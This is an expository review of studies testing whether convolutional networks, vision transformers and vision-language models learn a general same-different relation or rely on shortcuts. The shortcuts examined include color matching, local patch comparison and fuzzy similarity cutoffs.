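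Both the journal results and the earlier ones were better than the near-chance scores on the two-pixel outlines described in press coverage of an earlier version. In *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, Puebla and Bowers (2021) had already reported scores of 0.7 to 0.8 for their best network on wider lines, although they warned in the abstract that subtle differences could reduce performance to chance. The 2021 "lines" were also different objects, pairs of separate vertical lines that could vary only in spacing. ResNet-50 did badly on both versions.

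Changing the network or its pretraining altered scores on some styles, but the overall pattern stayed mostly the same. Pretraining on human-made sketches instead of photographs made little difference. ResNet-152 did better than ResNet-50 on wider lines and filled shapes, but it had the lowest score of any ResNet on scrambled shapes. The best alternative was a relation network, which compares every pair of image locations, this time built on a pretrained ResNet-50. It scored at least 0.8 on five of the nine styles, including wider lines and scrambled shapes, and its score on filled shapes was acceptable. Its scores on random color, lines and arrows remained poor.

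### More styles and a second task

Training only on thin black curves may have been too narrow. In a second simulation, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on the original images and eight of the new styles, then tested them on the ninth, repeating this for each style. The relation network now scored at least 0.8 on every style except lines and arrows. All the networks still did poorly on lines and scored near the border between poor and acceptable on arrows. ResNet-152 also did poorly on scrambled and random-color shapes, so the larger network benefited less from the varied training than ResNet-50 did.

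In these tests the networks had still never trained on images in the test style. The third simulation gave them that experience without revealing the same–different answers. Every image got a second label, which indicated whether the lower shape was to the right or left of the upper one. The ResNets learned both tasks together by minimizing

$$L = \sum_i \left[ w_i \, \mathrm{CE}(y_i, \hat{y}_i) + \mathrm{CE}(z_i, \hat{z}_i) \right],$$

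where $y_i$ is the same–different label of image $i$, $z_i$ is its position label, the hats mark the network's outputs, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The weight $w_i$ was 1 for images in the original style and 0 for all others. Every style could therefore shape the network's filters through the position task, but only the original style taught it about sameness.

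All the networks learned the position task almost perfectly in every style. Their same–different judgments also improved, but the ResNets remained poor on lines and arrows, and the relation network remained poor on arrows. A variant replaced the position task with naming the style of each image. The networks learned this task well, with AUCs of at least 0.8 in every style, but it helped their same–different judgments less.

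The fourth simulation combined both kinds of help. The networks learned the position task in all ten styles and the same–different task in nine, so their training lacked only the same–different labels for the test style. They performed acceptably on arrows and scrambled shapes but still poorly on lines.

Puebla and Bowers argue that a network that had learned the relation would have improved evenly across the styles. That seems too strong, because if the styles differ in difficulty, one would expect uneven gains even from a network that compares shapes in a general way. In four of the styles (scrambled, lines, arrows and, to a lesser degree, regular polygons), the shapes in a "different" pair have much in common, so a network needs finer detail to tell them apart. The argument is stronger for random color and filled shapes, where the polygons differ from each other as much as those in the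 irregular style.

### One added line

In the fifth simulation, the networks trained on all ten styles and both tasks, and were then tested on four kinds of image they had never processed.

- The rectangles in a "different" pair differed in either width or height.
- The straight lines differed in length.
- The connected squares were pairs of squares joined at a corner, and the "different" pair had them joined at the opposite corner.
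- The connected circles were a large and a small circle, one above the other, and the "different" pair had them in opposite orders.

Every network scored nearly perfectly on the position task, even though these objects were new for that task as well. On the same–different task, the networks did acceptably on rectangles and poorly on the other three.

The connected squares are the most instructive case because they are almost identical to the "lines" from the training set. Each line is an open square facing down and an open square facing up, joined end to end and offset diagonally. A single horizontal stroke through the middle closes both squares. Adding this stroke to both objects does not change whether they match.

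Puebla and Bowers took the best instance of each network and plotted the "same" scores of its "same" and "different" images. For lines, which were in the training data, the two groups hardly overlapped. For connected squares they overlapped heavily, because many "different" pairs now received high "same" scores. The researchers also calculated the cutoff for each kind of image that maximized the combined true-positive and true-negative rates, but even this cutoff could no longer separate the groups. False "same" answers also dominated on straight lines and connected circles. On rectangles, the scores of "different" pairs were spread over the whole range.

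The network may never have compared the lines. A line comes in only two forms, which are mirror images. A network could learn a detector for each form and output "different" whenever both detectors respond. If the extra stroke kept the detectors from responding, the network would call every pair of connected squares "same". This is a guess that the simulation didn't test, but it would explain both the good result on lines and the kind of error that followed.

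### Separate channels for the two objects

Kim and colleagues found in 2018 that a Siamese network, which receives the two items in separate images, easily learned the PSVRT version of the task. They did not test it on a new kind of item. Puebla and Bowers later built Siamese networks from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, using the same ResNet to process both objects.

After training on irregular polygons alone, the ResNet-50 version was acceptable on arrows and poor on scrambled shapes and lines. It no longer failed on random color or filled shapes. Training on all nine new styles raised performance on connected squares from poor to excellent, although generalization to the four later kinds of image was still imperfect. Puebla and Bowers emphasize the remaining failures and conclude that separating the objects is not sufficient. The improvements matter just as much for explaining why the networks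 failed in the first place.

### Could the networks simply fail to see the new shapes?

Failure on a new drawing style does not by itself show that a network relies on a shortcut. The network might have a general method for comparing two descriptions but describe filled shapes or arrows badly. Similarly, a person with blurred vision can understand what "same" means and still misjudge two small arrows.

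Puebla and Bowers answer this worry with the second task, which they say ensured that the networks could process the test images. The near-perfect position scores do show that the networks could detect the new objects and separate two of them from the background. But locating a shape is much easier than encoding it. If a gray smudge replaced each shape, a network could still judge which one was further to the right, but the same–different task would become impossible.

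The style-naming task requires somewhat more, since a network has to distinguish arrows from polygons. It does not have to distinguish one arrow from another, because both shapes in an image belong to the same style.

The AUC deals with a different worry, because a mere shift of the threshold would not lower it. There is one gap in this argument, which concerns styles that vary from image to image. Suppose the random-color images come in $k$ equally common colors. Within each color, "same" pairs score slightly higher than "different" pairs, but the scores for different colors lie much further apart. A random "same" image then outscores a random "different" one only if its color ranks at least as high, so the AUC over all the images is

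$$\frac{k+1}{2k}.$$

The AUC is then 0.75 for two colors and 0.6 for five, even though a separate cutoff for each color would give perfect accuracy. A model can therefore have a low AUC on random color and still judge well within each color. This objection does not apply to filled shapes, which are always black.

The excess of false "same" answers doesn't decide between the explanations either. A network would make these errors if it accepted any rough match. It would also make them if it compared its descriptions of the shapes accurately but those descriptions left out whatever distinguishes the shapes, because the descriptions would then match. Poor vision produces errors in both directions only when it adds random noise to the descriptions.

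The Siamese networks provide better evidence. To do well on connected squares, the shared ResNet has to produce different numbers for the two forms of the object, and it did so without training on connected squares. It did the same for random-color and filled polygons. So a ResNet can detect the relevant differences in at least some of the new styles when each object is in its own image. This suggests that part of the ordinary networks' difficulty comes from having to encode and compare two objects in the same picture. The comparison isn't exact, though, because fine-tuning on separated objects may also have given the Siamese network better filters.

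A later study weakens the evidence for a shortcut in one of the styles, lines. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on a mixture of styles that included lines and arrows. It reached high accuracy on new arrows but not on new lines, even though its validation error had stopped falling by the end of training. Its failure on lines when it has not trained on them may therefore mean only that lines are hard for it to tell apart. Arrows are a better test case, because ResNet-50 can learn them from labelled examples but fails on them without that training.

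### Choosing the better match

The 2024 study also includes a match-to-sample task, which helps separate a network's ability to see likeness from its ability to judge sameness. Each image shows a sample shape at the top and two candidates below, and the network has to choose the candidate that matches. It only needs to determine which candidate is more like the sample, whereas in the same–different task it also needs to decide how alike two shapes must be to count as the same.

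The experiment compared ResNet-50 with several networks whose designs encourage them to treat objects separately. Each network was trained on the original SVRT shapes, separately for each task, then tested on the nine styles from 2022 and the four later sets. The table gives average accuracy over all 13, where chance is 50%.

| Network | How it handles objects | Match-to-sample | Same–different |
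|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No special mechanism | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| GAMR | Attends to one place after another and stores the results in a memory | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| OCRA | Takes a series of glimpses and redraws the image | 86.4% | 75.9% |
| OCRAbs | Sorts the image into object "slots" and compares them | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| RViT | Passes its own output repeatedly through a vision transformer | 81.7% | 67.5% |
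| SA-RN | Sorts the image into slots and applies a relation network | 81.7% | 67.2% |

All six had scored about 99% on match-to-sample in the original style, and ResNet-50 had scored 99.0% on same–different. A CLIP-pretrained vision transformer averaged 72.7% on same–different across the new styles.

RViT and SA-RN chose the right match more than 80% of the time in styles where they judged sameness correctly only about two thirds of the time. They can evidently extract enough from unfamiliar shapes to pick out a match, so poor perception cannot fully explain their weak same–different scores. Some of the gap may come from the cutoff, because this study measured accuracy rather than AUC. ResNet-50 did badly on both tasks, so poor encoding of the new shapes could still explain its results.

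The networks also differed in which styles they failed on. GAMR had its lowest same–different accuracy on filled shapes, on which the CLIP transformer did well. This difference makes it hard to attribute the failures to the images alone, and every new style contains enough information for a correct answer.

Passing all 13 tests wouldn't prove much by itself, either. Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, examined ESBN, a network that receives the two objects one after the other as separate images and had a reputation for learning abstract rules. It could learn the same–different task only when both objects were centered in their images, not when they appeared in random places. The 2024 study found that ESBN generalized perfectly to every new style when the objects were centered. But two identical objects in the same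 position make two identical images, so ESBN could compare the whole images without representing the objects.

### What the failures refute

The poor scores do refute the claim that these networks judge sameness regardless of what the objects look like. A relational representation has to stay constant across objects, so an answer that changes when the outline is filled in does not come from one. This holds even if the network fails because it encodes the new drawings badly. In that case, it has at best a general way to compare descriptions, but its descriptions work only for thin outlines.

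Whether to call that a shortcut depends partly on the definition. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut only by a rule's results, so "compare the outputs of the thin-outline filters" would count as one. But the two diagnoses suggest different remedies. Better training on shapes might be enough to repair the network's descriptions of them, while a network that has learned detectors for particular shapes would need to learn to compare shapes.

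In 2022, Puebla and Bowers drew the broader conclusion that current deep convolutional networks cannot learn the relation. Puebla told Nautilus that such networks were very unlikely to solve the problem without some added mechanism. Christina Funke, first author on *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, agreed that the networks were not generalizing but advised great care about claims that CNNs in general cannot learn the concept. Her caution seems right, because the simulations tested a few designs with one training method, and *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* has since reported that CNN designs that fail after conventional training can succeed after meta-training.

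### Rounded shapes and rectangles

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), a separate group, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, tested whether the trouble extends to other relations and compared networks directly with people. For their same–different experiment, they made 20 rounded, irregular shapes by pushing ten points on a circle inward or outward and drawing a smooth curve through them. Each image contained two shapes at random positions and sizes, and size did not affect the answer. They made 10,000 "same" and 10,000 "different" images and held back a fifth for validation.

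The experiment used two CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and the older, shallower AlexNet. When only AlexNet's last layer was trained, its validation accuracy was 54.4%, which suggests that ImageNet training had not produced a usable signal for sameness. When all layers were trained, accuracy rose to 82.2%. (The article's abstract gives 82.2% as the result of training only the last layer.) ResNet-50, with all layers trained, scored 49.7% after 10 passes through the images and 56.0% after 70.

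The tests used two sets of 60 images, one with new shapes made by the same procedure and the other with rectangles. Two rectangles counted as the "same" if they had the same proportions.

| Test | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images with the 20 training shapes | 82.2% | 56.0% |
| New rounded shapes | 58% | 45% |
| Rectangles | 50% | 50% |

With only 60 images, AlexNet's 58% on new shapes is not clearly better than guessing. Coin flipping would do at least as well about one time in eight. But the drop from 82.2% is large enough to matter, and it happened without any change in drawing style, since the same procedure produced the old and new shapes. Twenty shapes make only 20 "same" pairs and 190 "different" pairs, so this looks like the memorization that Kim and colleagues found with 11 colored objects, except that AlexNet had to recognize each pair at many positions and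 sizes.

AlexNet produced the output "same" for every pair of rectangles. Baker and colleagues suggest that the network had been comparing local features, such as the outline's curvature at different points. Rounded shapes differ in these features, but every rectangle has straight sides and four right angles, so a network that compares only such features would classify all rectangles as the same. If so, poor perception and the shortcut are the same fault, because the network compares the shapes but leaves out the proportions that determine the answer. The test measured accuracy with a fixed cutoff, so AlexNet may still have given matching rectangles slightly higher scores.

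The ResNet-50 result is weaker evidence because the network had not learned the training task. It had no rule to generalize, so its chance scores on new shapes were to be expected. It may also have needed more training. Seventy passes through 16,000 images come to about 1.1 million presentations, whereas Messina and colleagues' ResNet-18 needed the equivalent of 7 million on the SVRT problem that combines resizing with rotation. Baker and colleagues were puzzled that the deeper network did worse. One possible explanation they mention is that AlexNet's two fully connected layers before its output layer help it relate distant parts of an image.

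People had no such difficulty. Six undergraduates who worked in the laboratory but did not know the study's purpose viewed 150 of the training images for half a second each. Nobody told them the rule, but they received feedback after every answer. They were about 90% correct over the last 100 images, and their accuracy did not fall significantly when they judged new shapes or rectangles without feedback. The group was small, but the result answers the objection that the rectangle images were too hard for anyone to judge.

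### A network built for comparison

Much of the same team then used a twin network built from AlexNet sub-networks pretrained on ImageNet (Kellman, Baker and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, conference poster). They expected a network with a comparison built into its structure to learn and generalize the relation better than an ordinary CNN.

The objects could match or differ in color, texture or shape. In each of three conditions, two of these properties mattered, and a "same" pair could match on either one. In the color–shape condition, for example, two objects could count as the same because their colors matched or because their shapes did, and texture was irrelevant. This rule is more complicated than an exact match, so the results are hard to compare directly with those on the SVRT. The test used new colors, textures or shapes for the properties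 that had mattered in training.

The twin network's best test accuracy was 62%, on new colors and textures after training on color and texture. Its accuracy did not exceed 55% on any other test. People who had trained on 256 examples scored about 80% on the new values, slightly above their accuracy at the end of training. So the network generalized badly even to new values of a property it had learned to compare, although it did not have to separate the objects first.

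During training, people did better in the two conditions in which shape mattered than in the color–texture condition, whereas the network did better in the color–texture condition.

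## Do networks compare color and texture instead of shape?

In a study first posted in October 2023 and later revised, Tartaglini and colleagues had already found that some networks relied more on color and texture than on shape. They removed color and texture from the images, then used objects that matched in some of the three features but differed in others.

### Four sets of objects

The study used four kinds of object:

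- squiggles, with thickened lines
- handwritten characters, which have no color or texture
- colored shapes, which combine 16 outlines with various colors and textures
- photographs of objects

For each set, the researchers trained networks on 6,400 images, half of them showing "same" pairs, and tested them on images of new objects. The squiggles or characters in a "different" pair differ only in shape, while colored shapes and photographs also differ in color and texture.

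The reported results are medians over five training runs of each network. Each run used a different random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. A pretrained network started from the same weights in all five runs, so its runs differed only in the order of the training images.

### Removing color, then texture

The first edit used three versions of the colored shapes: the originals, a grayscale version, and a "masked" version with every pixel of the object painted the same gray. Grayscale removes color but keeps texture, while masking removes both and leaves only the outline. Neither change affects the correct answers.

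A ViT trained from scratch on the colored version scored 92.9% on new colored shapes, but only 66.2% on grayscale shapes and 62.6% on masked ones. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that it had learned to compare color.

The drop alone doesn't prove that, because the network might simply have extracted gray shapes badly. Nor do the scores fit a pure color rule exactly, since such a rule would score 50% on masked shapes, well below 62.6%. (Grayscale is a less strict test, because a red and a yellow object still differ in brightness.)

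Other networks appeared not to rely on color or texture. A CLIP-pretrained ViT trained on colored shapes scored 98.6% on grayscale versions and 98.2% on masked ones. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 82.6% on colored shapes and 82.3% on masked ones, which the researchers took as a sign that it had no preference for color or texture.

A network that passes this test may still favor color. It could compare color whenever color varies and compare shape only when it doesn't. To find out which property the network relies on more, an experimenter needs images whose objects match in one property and differ in the other.

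### Eight combinations of color, texture and shape

Tartaglini and colleagues made eight test sets of 6,400 images each, one for each combination of matching or differing color, texture and shape. In one set, for example, the two objects have the same color but different textures and shapes. The researchers recorded how often each network answered "same" on each set.

Each candidate rule predicts a different pattern of answers. A network that compares only color should answer "same" on the four sets with matching colors and "different" on the other four. A network that follows the rule it was trained on should answer "same" only when all three properties match. The first four rows below give these predictions, and the rest give the results. All the test objects had colors and textures, even for networks trained on grayscale or masked shapes.

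| Rule, or network and its training images | None match | Shape | Texture | Texture, shape | Color | Color, shape | Color, texture | All match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Color only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Texture only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
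| ViT from scratch, colored | 15% | 15% | 17% | 16% | 86% | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT, colored | 0% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 41% | 89% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT, grayscale | 0% | 0% | 1% | 6% | 2% | 26% | 59% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT, masked | 0% | 4% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 47% | 2% | 100% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, colored | 15% | 49% | 17% | 59% | 39% | 94% | 43% | 100% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, masked | 4% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 92% | 7% | 100% |

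The ViT trained from scratch comes close to following the color rule. It called 86% of pairs "same" when only their colors matched, but 15% when only their shapes matched. It also called 15% of pairs "same" when nothing matched, so a matching shape on its own made no difference. Poor perception of gray objects can't explain this pattern, because these objects had the kinds of colors and textures the network had trained on.

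The CLIP ViT trained on colored shapes followed none of the single-property rules. It rejected most pairs that matched only in color but accepted 89% of those that matched in both color and texture. It behaves as if it adds points for each matching property and answers "same" when the total is high enough. Suppose color is worth 8 points, texture 5 and shape 3. Color and texture then total 13 points, color and shape 11, and texture and shape 8, the same as color alone. These invented weights rank the eight sets in nearly the same order as how often the network answered "same".

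Both networks had scored high on the ordinary test. The CLIP ViT made almost no errors on the two sets that resemble the training task, where either everything matches or nothing does. It made mistakes on combinations that its training images never contained.

### Training on outlines alone

After training on masked shapes, the CLIP ViT classified as "same" only 2% of pairs that matched in color and texture but not in shape, compared with 89% after training on colored shapes. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the network learns to compare shapes only when there is nothing else to compare in its training images.

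But this network compares more than shape. It answered "same" for 4% of pairs when only the shapes matched and for 47% when the colors matched too, while a network that compared only shape would have accepted all of these pairs. Still, it rarely answered "same" unless the shapes matched.

This could happen because all the masked objects in the training images were the same gray, so the network never had to classify two objects with the same shape and different colors. It would score equally well in training whether it ignored color or treated a difference in color as one more reason to answer "different".

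By contrast, after the same kind of training, the CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 judged at least 90% of pairs with matching shapes to be the same, whatever their colors and textures, and at most 7% of pairs with different shapes. This is the closest any network in the study came to comparing shape alone.

Whether that is a success depends on the definition of "same". The study counts a pair as "same" only if the two match pixel for pixel, so all six mixed sets contain only "different" pairs and every "same" answer on them is an error. Averaged over those sets, the masked-trained ResNet-50 was wrong 49% of the time and the masked-trained ViT 13%. If "same" meant "same shape", the ResNet would be right on nearly all pairs, and the ViT would miss most of the pairs that match only in shape.

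### The two tests disagree

The masking results and the eight-way results are difficult to reconcile. Two different masked shapes have the same color and no texture, so they match in everything but shape. If a network treats gray objects as it treats colored ones, the eight-way test predicts its accuracy on masked shapes:

$$\frac{p_{\text{all}} + (1 - p_{\text{CT}})}{2}$$

Here $p_{\text{all}}$ is the share of "same" answers when all three properties match, and $p_{\text{CT}}$ is the share when only color and texture match. For the CLIP ViT trained on colored shapes, the prediction is $(1.00 + 0.11)/2$, or 55.5%, but the published score on masked shapes is 98.2%.

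The study's appendix also gives scores on grayscale photographs, and most of these are much closer to the predictions. All the networks in the next table were trained on colored shapes.

| Network | Predicted for masked shapes | Published for masked shapes | Published for grayscale photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT from scratch | 50.5% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 59% | 99.3% | about 56% |
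| ViT, CLIP | 55.5% | 98.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 from scratch | 59.5% | 82.3% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.5% | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 76.5% | 90.8% | 76.3% |

The simplest explanation is that the labels for masked shapes and grayscale photographs were swapped. Another result also suggests a swap. An ImageNet-pretrained ViT trained on grayscale photographs reportedly scored 54.0% on new grayscale photographs, but 99.9% on color photographs and 99.7% on masked shapes. It would be strange for a network to fail only on the kind of image it was trained on.

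This possible error is inferred from the published numbers and has not been confirmed, and the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50's results fit the labels as published. The networks may also treat flat gray objects differently from colored ones, but that would not explain the 54.0%.

If the labels are swapped, the evidence that the ViT trained from scratch relies on color gets stronger, because its accuracy on masked shapes becomes 50.7%, almost exactly the accuracy expected from a color rule. The CLIP ViT's near-perfect score on masked shapes falls to 60.6%, so it would no longer appear to pass the first test. The same goes for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, which in the eight-way test accepted 71% of pairs that matched in color and texture but only 29% of those that matched in shape. The eight-way results are safer evidence because they don't depend on these labels.

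### Training on one set and testing on another

Testing a network on a different set of objects gives further evidence about what it compares. The table shows the CLIP ViT's median accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, followed by the AUC, for each training set (rows) and test set (columns).

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Colored shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 100%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.00 | 99%, 1.00 | 97%, 1.00 |
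| Characters | 60%, 0.93 | 99%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Colored shapes | 50%, 0.62 | 56%, 0.91 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Photographs | 50%, 0.63 | 68%, 0.93 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |

After training on colored shapes, the network scored 100% on photographs but 50.0% on squiggles, where color and texture give no information. Two different objects in photographs usually differ in color and texture, so a network that compared only those properties would also do well on photographs. The photograph score alone is therefore not strong evidence of a general same–different rule, even though photographs look nothing like the training images.

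By contrast, the network trained on squiggles averaged 97.8% on the other three sets. Squiggles have no color or texture, so the network had to learn to compare shapes. It can also classify colored objects this way, because "different" objects in those sets also differ in shape.

The network trained on colored shapes classified only 56% of character images correctly, but its AUC of 0.91 means that its outputs contained a good deal of information about whether the shapes matched. Its cutoff for answering "same" was too low for characters, which all look alike in color and texture. On squiggles its AUC was only 0.62, so no cutoff would have produced good accuracy.

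Removing color and texture from the training images raised accuracy on characters from 56.0% after training on colored shapes to 63.5% after grayscale shapes and 93.3% after masked ones. All three training sets had the same 16 outlines, so a lack of varied outlines can't explain why the colored version did worse. Accuracy on squiggles was still only 55.6% after masked training. The 16 masked shapes allow only 16 "same" pairs and 120 "different" ones, few enough that a network could partly memorize them.

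Squiggle training did not solve the problem in general, however. An ImageNet-pretrained ViT trained on squiggles scored 95.4% on new squiggles but only 57.6% on colored shapes. The ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 did about as badly on colored shapes and photographs, mostly because it labeled "same" pairs "different". A network that ignores shape would be expected to make the opposite error. Learning to compare the outlines of black squiggles was evidently not enough to make these networks compare colored objects.

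Even in the best combination, CLIP ViTs trained on squiggles, one of the five models did substantially worse than the rest on all three sets it was not trained on. All five had the same starting weights and training images, so only the order of the images could have made the difference. The median does not reflect this failure. Five runs are too few to estimate how common such failures are, since the 95% confidence interval for one failure in five runs from about 1% to 72%. Two of the five CLIP ResNet-50s trained on characters failed in a similar way.

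### Is this a general bias toward texture?

In an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 relied more on shape than on texture. They connected the experiment to earlier claims that ImageNet-trained CNNs do the opposite when they recognize objects. After the network was trained on colored shapes, a matching texture made it answer "same" at most 10 percentage points more often, regardless of whether shape or color matched. A matching shape added 34 to 57 points, and a matching color added 24 to 45.

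Studies also disagree about the recognition claim. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects it, based on experiments that suppress image features in a controlled way. But *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that networks are considerably more texture-biased than people when images lack shading and other cues to depth. When shape and texture conflicted, five leading networks identified objects by shape somewhat more often than by texture (35% of trials versus 27%). People told to go by shape succeeded in 87% of trials, but the networks received no such instruction, so the comparison is not exact.

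A network could rely on different properties when comparing two objects than when recognizing one. The results on same–different judgments suggest that whether a network prefers color, texture or shape depends on the network, its pretraining and the images used to train it. The main shortcut was color for the ViT trained from scratch and color with texture for the CLIP ViT.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

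The more recent studies described here extend parts of this work, but none repeats the eight-way test. Kellman and colleagues come closest. Their twin network favored color and texture, which is consistent with the results for the two ViTs trained on colored shapes.

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* includes the random-color polygons that ordinary ResNets had failed on. A small CNN with six convolutional layers scored about 95% on them after meta-training on the other drawing styles. But color never distinguishes the two polygons in an image, so the test does not show what the network would do if color and shape indicated different answers.

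Larger models that process both images and text may have different preferences. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, gave three such models a few examples of a new category that could be defined by either shape or color, then tested how the models extended it. The models generally favored shape, and more strongly when the examples were images than when they were text. Because the task was about categories, the result does not show that the models would judge sameness by shape, but it is a reason not to assume that they share the small ViT's preference for color.

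Some errors in these models have little to do with which property they compare. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) tested eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 670 questions about photographs. Each question was whether two things had the same color or material, so the models were told which property to compare. Qwen3.5 was right on 97.0% of the "different" pairs but only 25.6% of the "same" pairs. InternVL3.5 did better on "same" pairs, with 76.2% right compared with 51.8% of "different" pairs.

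The researchers also had the models describe the color or material of each thing, then used a fixed rule to compare the descriptions. On average, two models gave the same direct answer to 66.6% of the questions, but their descriptions led to the same answer on 90.8%. Apparently, the models could extract much the same information from the photographs and differed mainly in whether they tended to answer "same" or "different".

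## Do networks match exact pixels or accept a close resemblance?

Of the networks Tartaglini and colleagues trained, the CLIP-pretrained ViT that learned from squiggles did best on unfamiliar objects. Its scores still leave open how closely two objects must match for it to output "same". It might be too strict and require them to be identical pixel for pixel, since every "same" pair in its training images was an exact copy. It would then misjudge two views of the same mug. Or it might be too lenient and output "same" whenever the objects' embeddings are close enough, which would lead it to misjudge two rectangles with slightly different proportions.

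### Training on random noise

When "same" means an exact copy, a network can compare one small patch of each object, such as the top left corner, instead of the whole objects. Tartaglini and colleagues found what looks like this shortcut in networks they trained on 64-by-64-pixel squares of random noise. They had reasoned that noise might force the networks to compare individual pixels, a method that should work on every kind of object as long as "same" pairs are exact copies.

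The noise-trained CLIP ViT scored 95.3% on new noise squares, 97.1% on colored shapes and 96.9% on photographs, but 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. The researchers write that it probably compared a small region of each object, perhaps two adjacent pixels in a corner. Two different colored objects usually differ at such a spot, but two different squiggles often don't, because most of the area around and inside a squiggle is blank. The CLIP ResNet-50 scored 94.9% on noise and no more than 61.2% on anything else.

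The ViT trained on squiggles does not fit this description, since it scored 97.7% on characters. It must combine information from a larger part of each object, but it might still, in effect, lay one outline over the other and check whether they coincide.

### Two views of the same mug

To test whether networks need an exact pixel match, Tartaglini and colleagues made 1,024 photorealistic images with Blender, a 3D modeling program. Each image shows two objects on a table, chosen from a set of 16 that includes a mug and a rubber duck. The camera has four possible angles, one object may partly hide the other, and each object has its own random rotation about its vertical axis. Eleven of the 16 objects look different when turned. No two objects in an image match pixel for pixel, so a network that required an exact match would output "different" every time and score 50%.

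The CLIP ViTs reached a median accuracy of 80–90% without any further training. The article's conclusion gives a figure of up to 95% for the squiggle-trained network. Scores for the individual networks appear only in a bar chart, and the 95% figure may come from a single run or from an easier version of the test in which both objects had the same rotation, though that version raised most networks' scores only slightly.

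This rules out exact pixel matching as the explanation for the CLIP ViTs' success. It is a weaker test of whether they compare shape, because the objects also differ in color and texture, and an object's color stays roughly the same from every angle. The CLIP ViTs trained on colored shapes and on photographs did well here, though both had scored 50% on squiggles. ImageNet-pretrained ViTs trained on the same two sets were the only other networks with some success. A loose comparison of color could produce this pattern.

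The set also has fewer independent cases than images. It contains 16 "same" pairs and 16 "different" pairs, with 32 images of each pair. A network that always misjudged four of the 32 pairs and made no other mistakes would score 87.5%.

None of the ResNets generalized consistently to these images, even with CLIP pretraining. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that ResNets may be prone to learning pixel-level rules. The textured table and wall could also have caused the inconsistency, because every object in the training images sat on a plain white background.

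### Rectangles and straight lines

The evidence that networks accept a close resemblance comes from the image sets that Puebla and Bowers made by redrawing the shapes of SVRT problem 1. Tartaglini and colleagues generated 6,400 images per set with the same code and tested the squiggle-trained CLIP ViT on them. Its AUC was perfect or nearly so on seven of the nine drawing styles, including the random-color and filled shapes on which ResNet-50 had failed. The objects in these sets vary greatly in size, whereas the training objects were all the same size.

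The exceptions were arrows and lines. The arrows may have been hard to perceive, because some overlap or lie closer together than any objects in the training images. The network output "same" for every image of lines.

It did the same on almost every image in the four additional sets. The table gives the share of "same" answers for the run with the median score and that run's average logit, the raw score for "same" before the network turns it into an answer. Half the images in each set are "different".

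| Set | How a "different" pair differs | "Same" answers | Average logit, "same" pairs | Average logit, "different" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | Width or height | 99.97% | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Straight lines | Length | 99.98% | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| Connected squares | Mirror images | 100.0% | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Connected circles | Large and small circle swapped | 99.95% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The average is higher for true matches in every set except connected squares. Tartaglini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network tells true matches from other pairs to some extent, but that its cutoff is too low for these objects. They call its method a "fuzzy" comparison, which accepts any pair whose embeddings are similar enough.

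### A cutoff that depends on the training objects

Researchers usually measure the closeness of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a network outputs "same" when this similarity is above a cutoff. In the invented example below, even two copies don't always reach 1, because their positions in the image affect their embeddings a little.

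| Objects | Similarity of "different" pairs | Similarity of "same" pairs | Accuracy with cutoff 0.88 | Accuracy with cutoff 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.50–0.80 | 0.97–1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 0.90–0.95 | 0.97–1.00 | 50% | 100% |
| Rectangles | 0.965–0.995 | 0.97–1.00 | 50% | 50% |

A network trained on photographs can fit its training images perfectly with any similarity cutoff between 0.80 and 0.97. With a cutoff of 0.88, however, it accepts every pair of squiggles as the same. A network trained on squiggles needs a cutoff between 0.95 and 0.97, which also works for photographs.

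This would explain much of the one-sided generalization between the real sets. Before any same–different training, the CLIP ViT's embeddings had an average similarity of 0.940 for squiggle images, 0.889 for characters, 0.861 for colored shapes and 0.805 for photographs. Training on squiggles carried over to the other three sets, but training on colored shapes or photographs did not carry over to squiggles. Noise was an exception to this pattern, because its images were the most alike (0.993) but it was poor training material, presumably because a small patch was enough to tell two squares apart.

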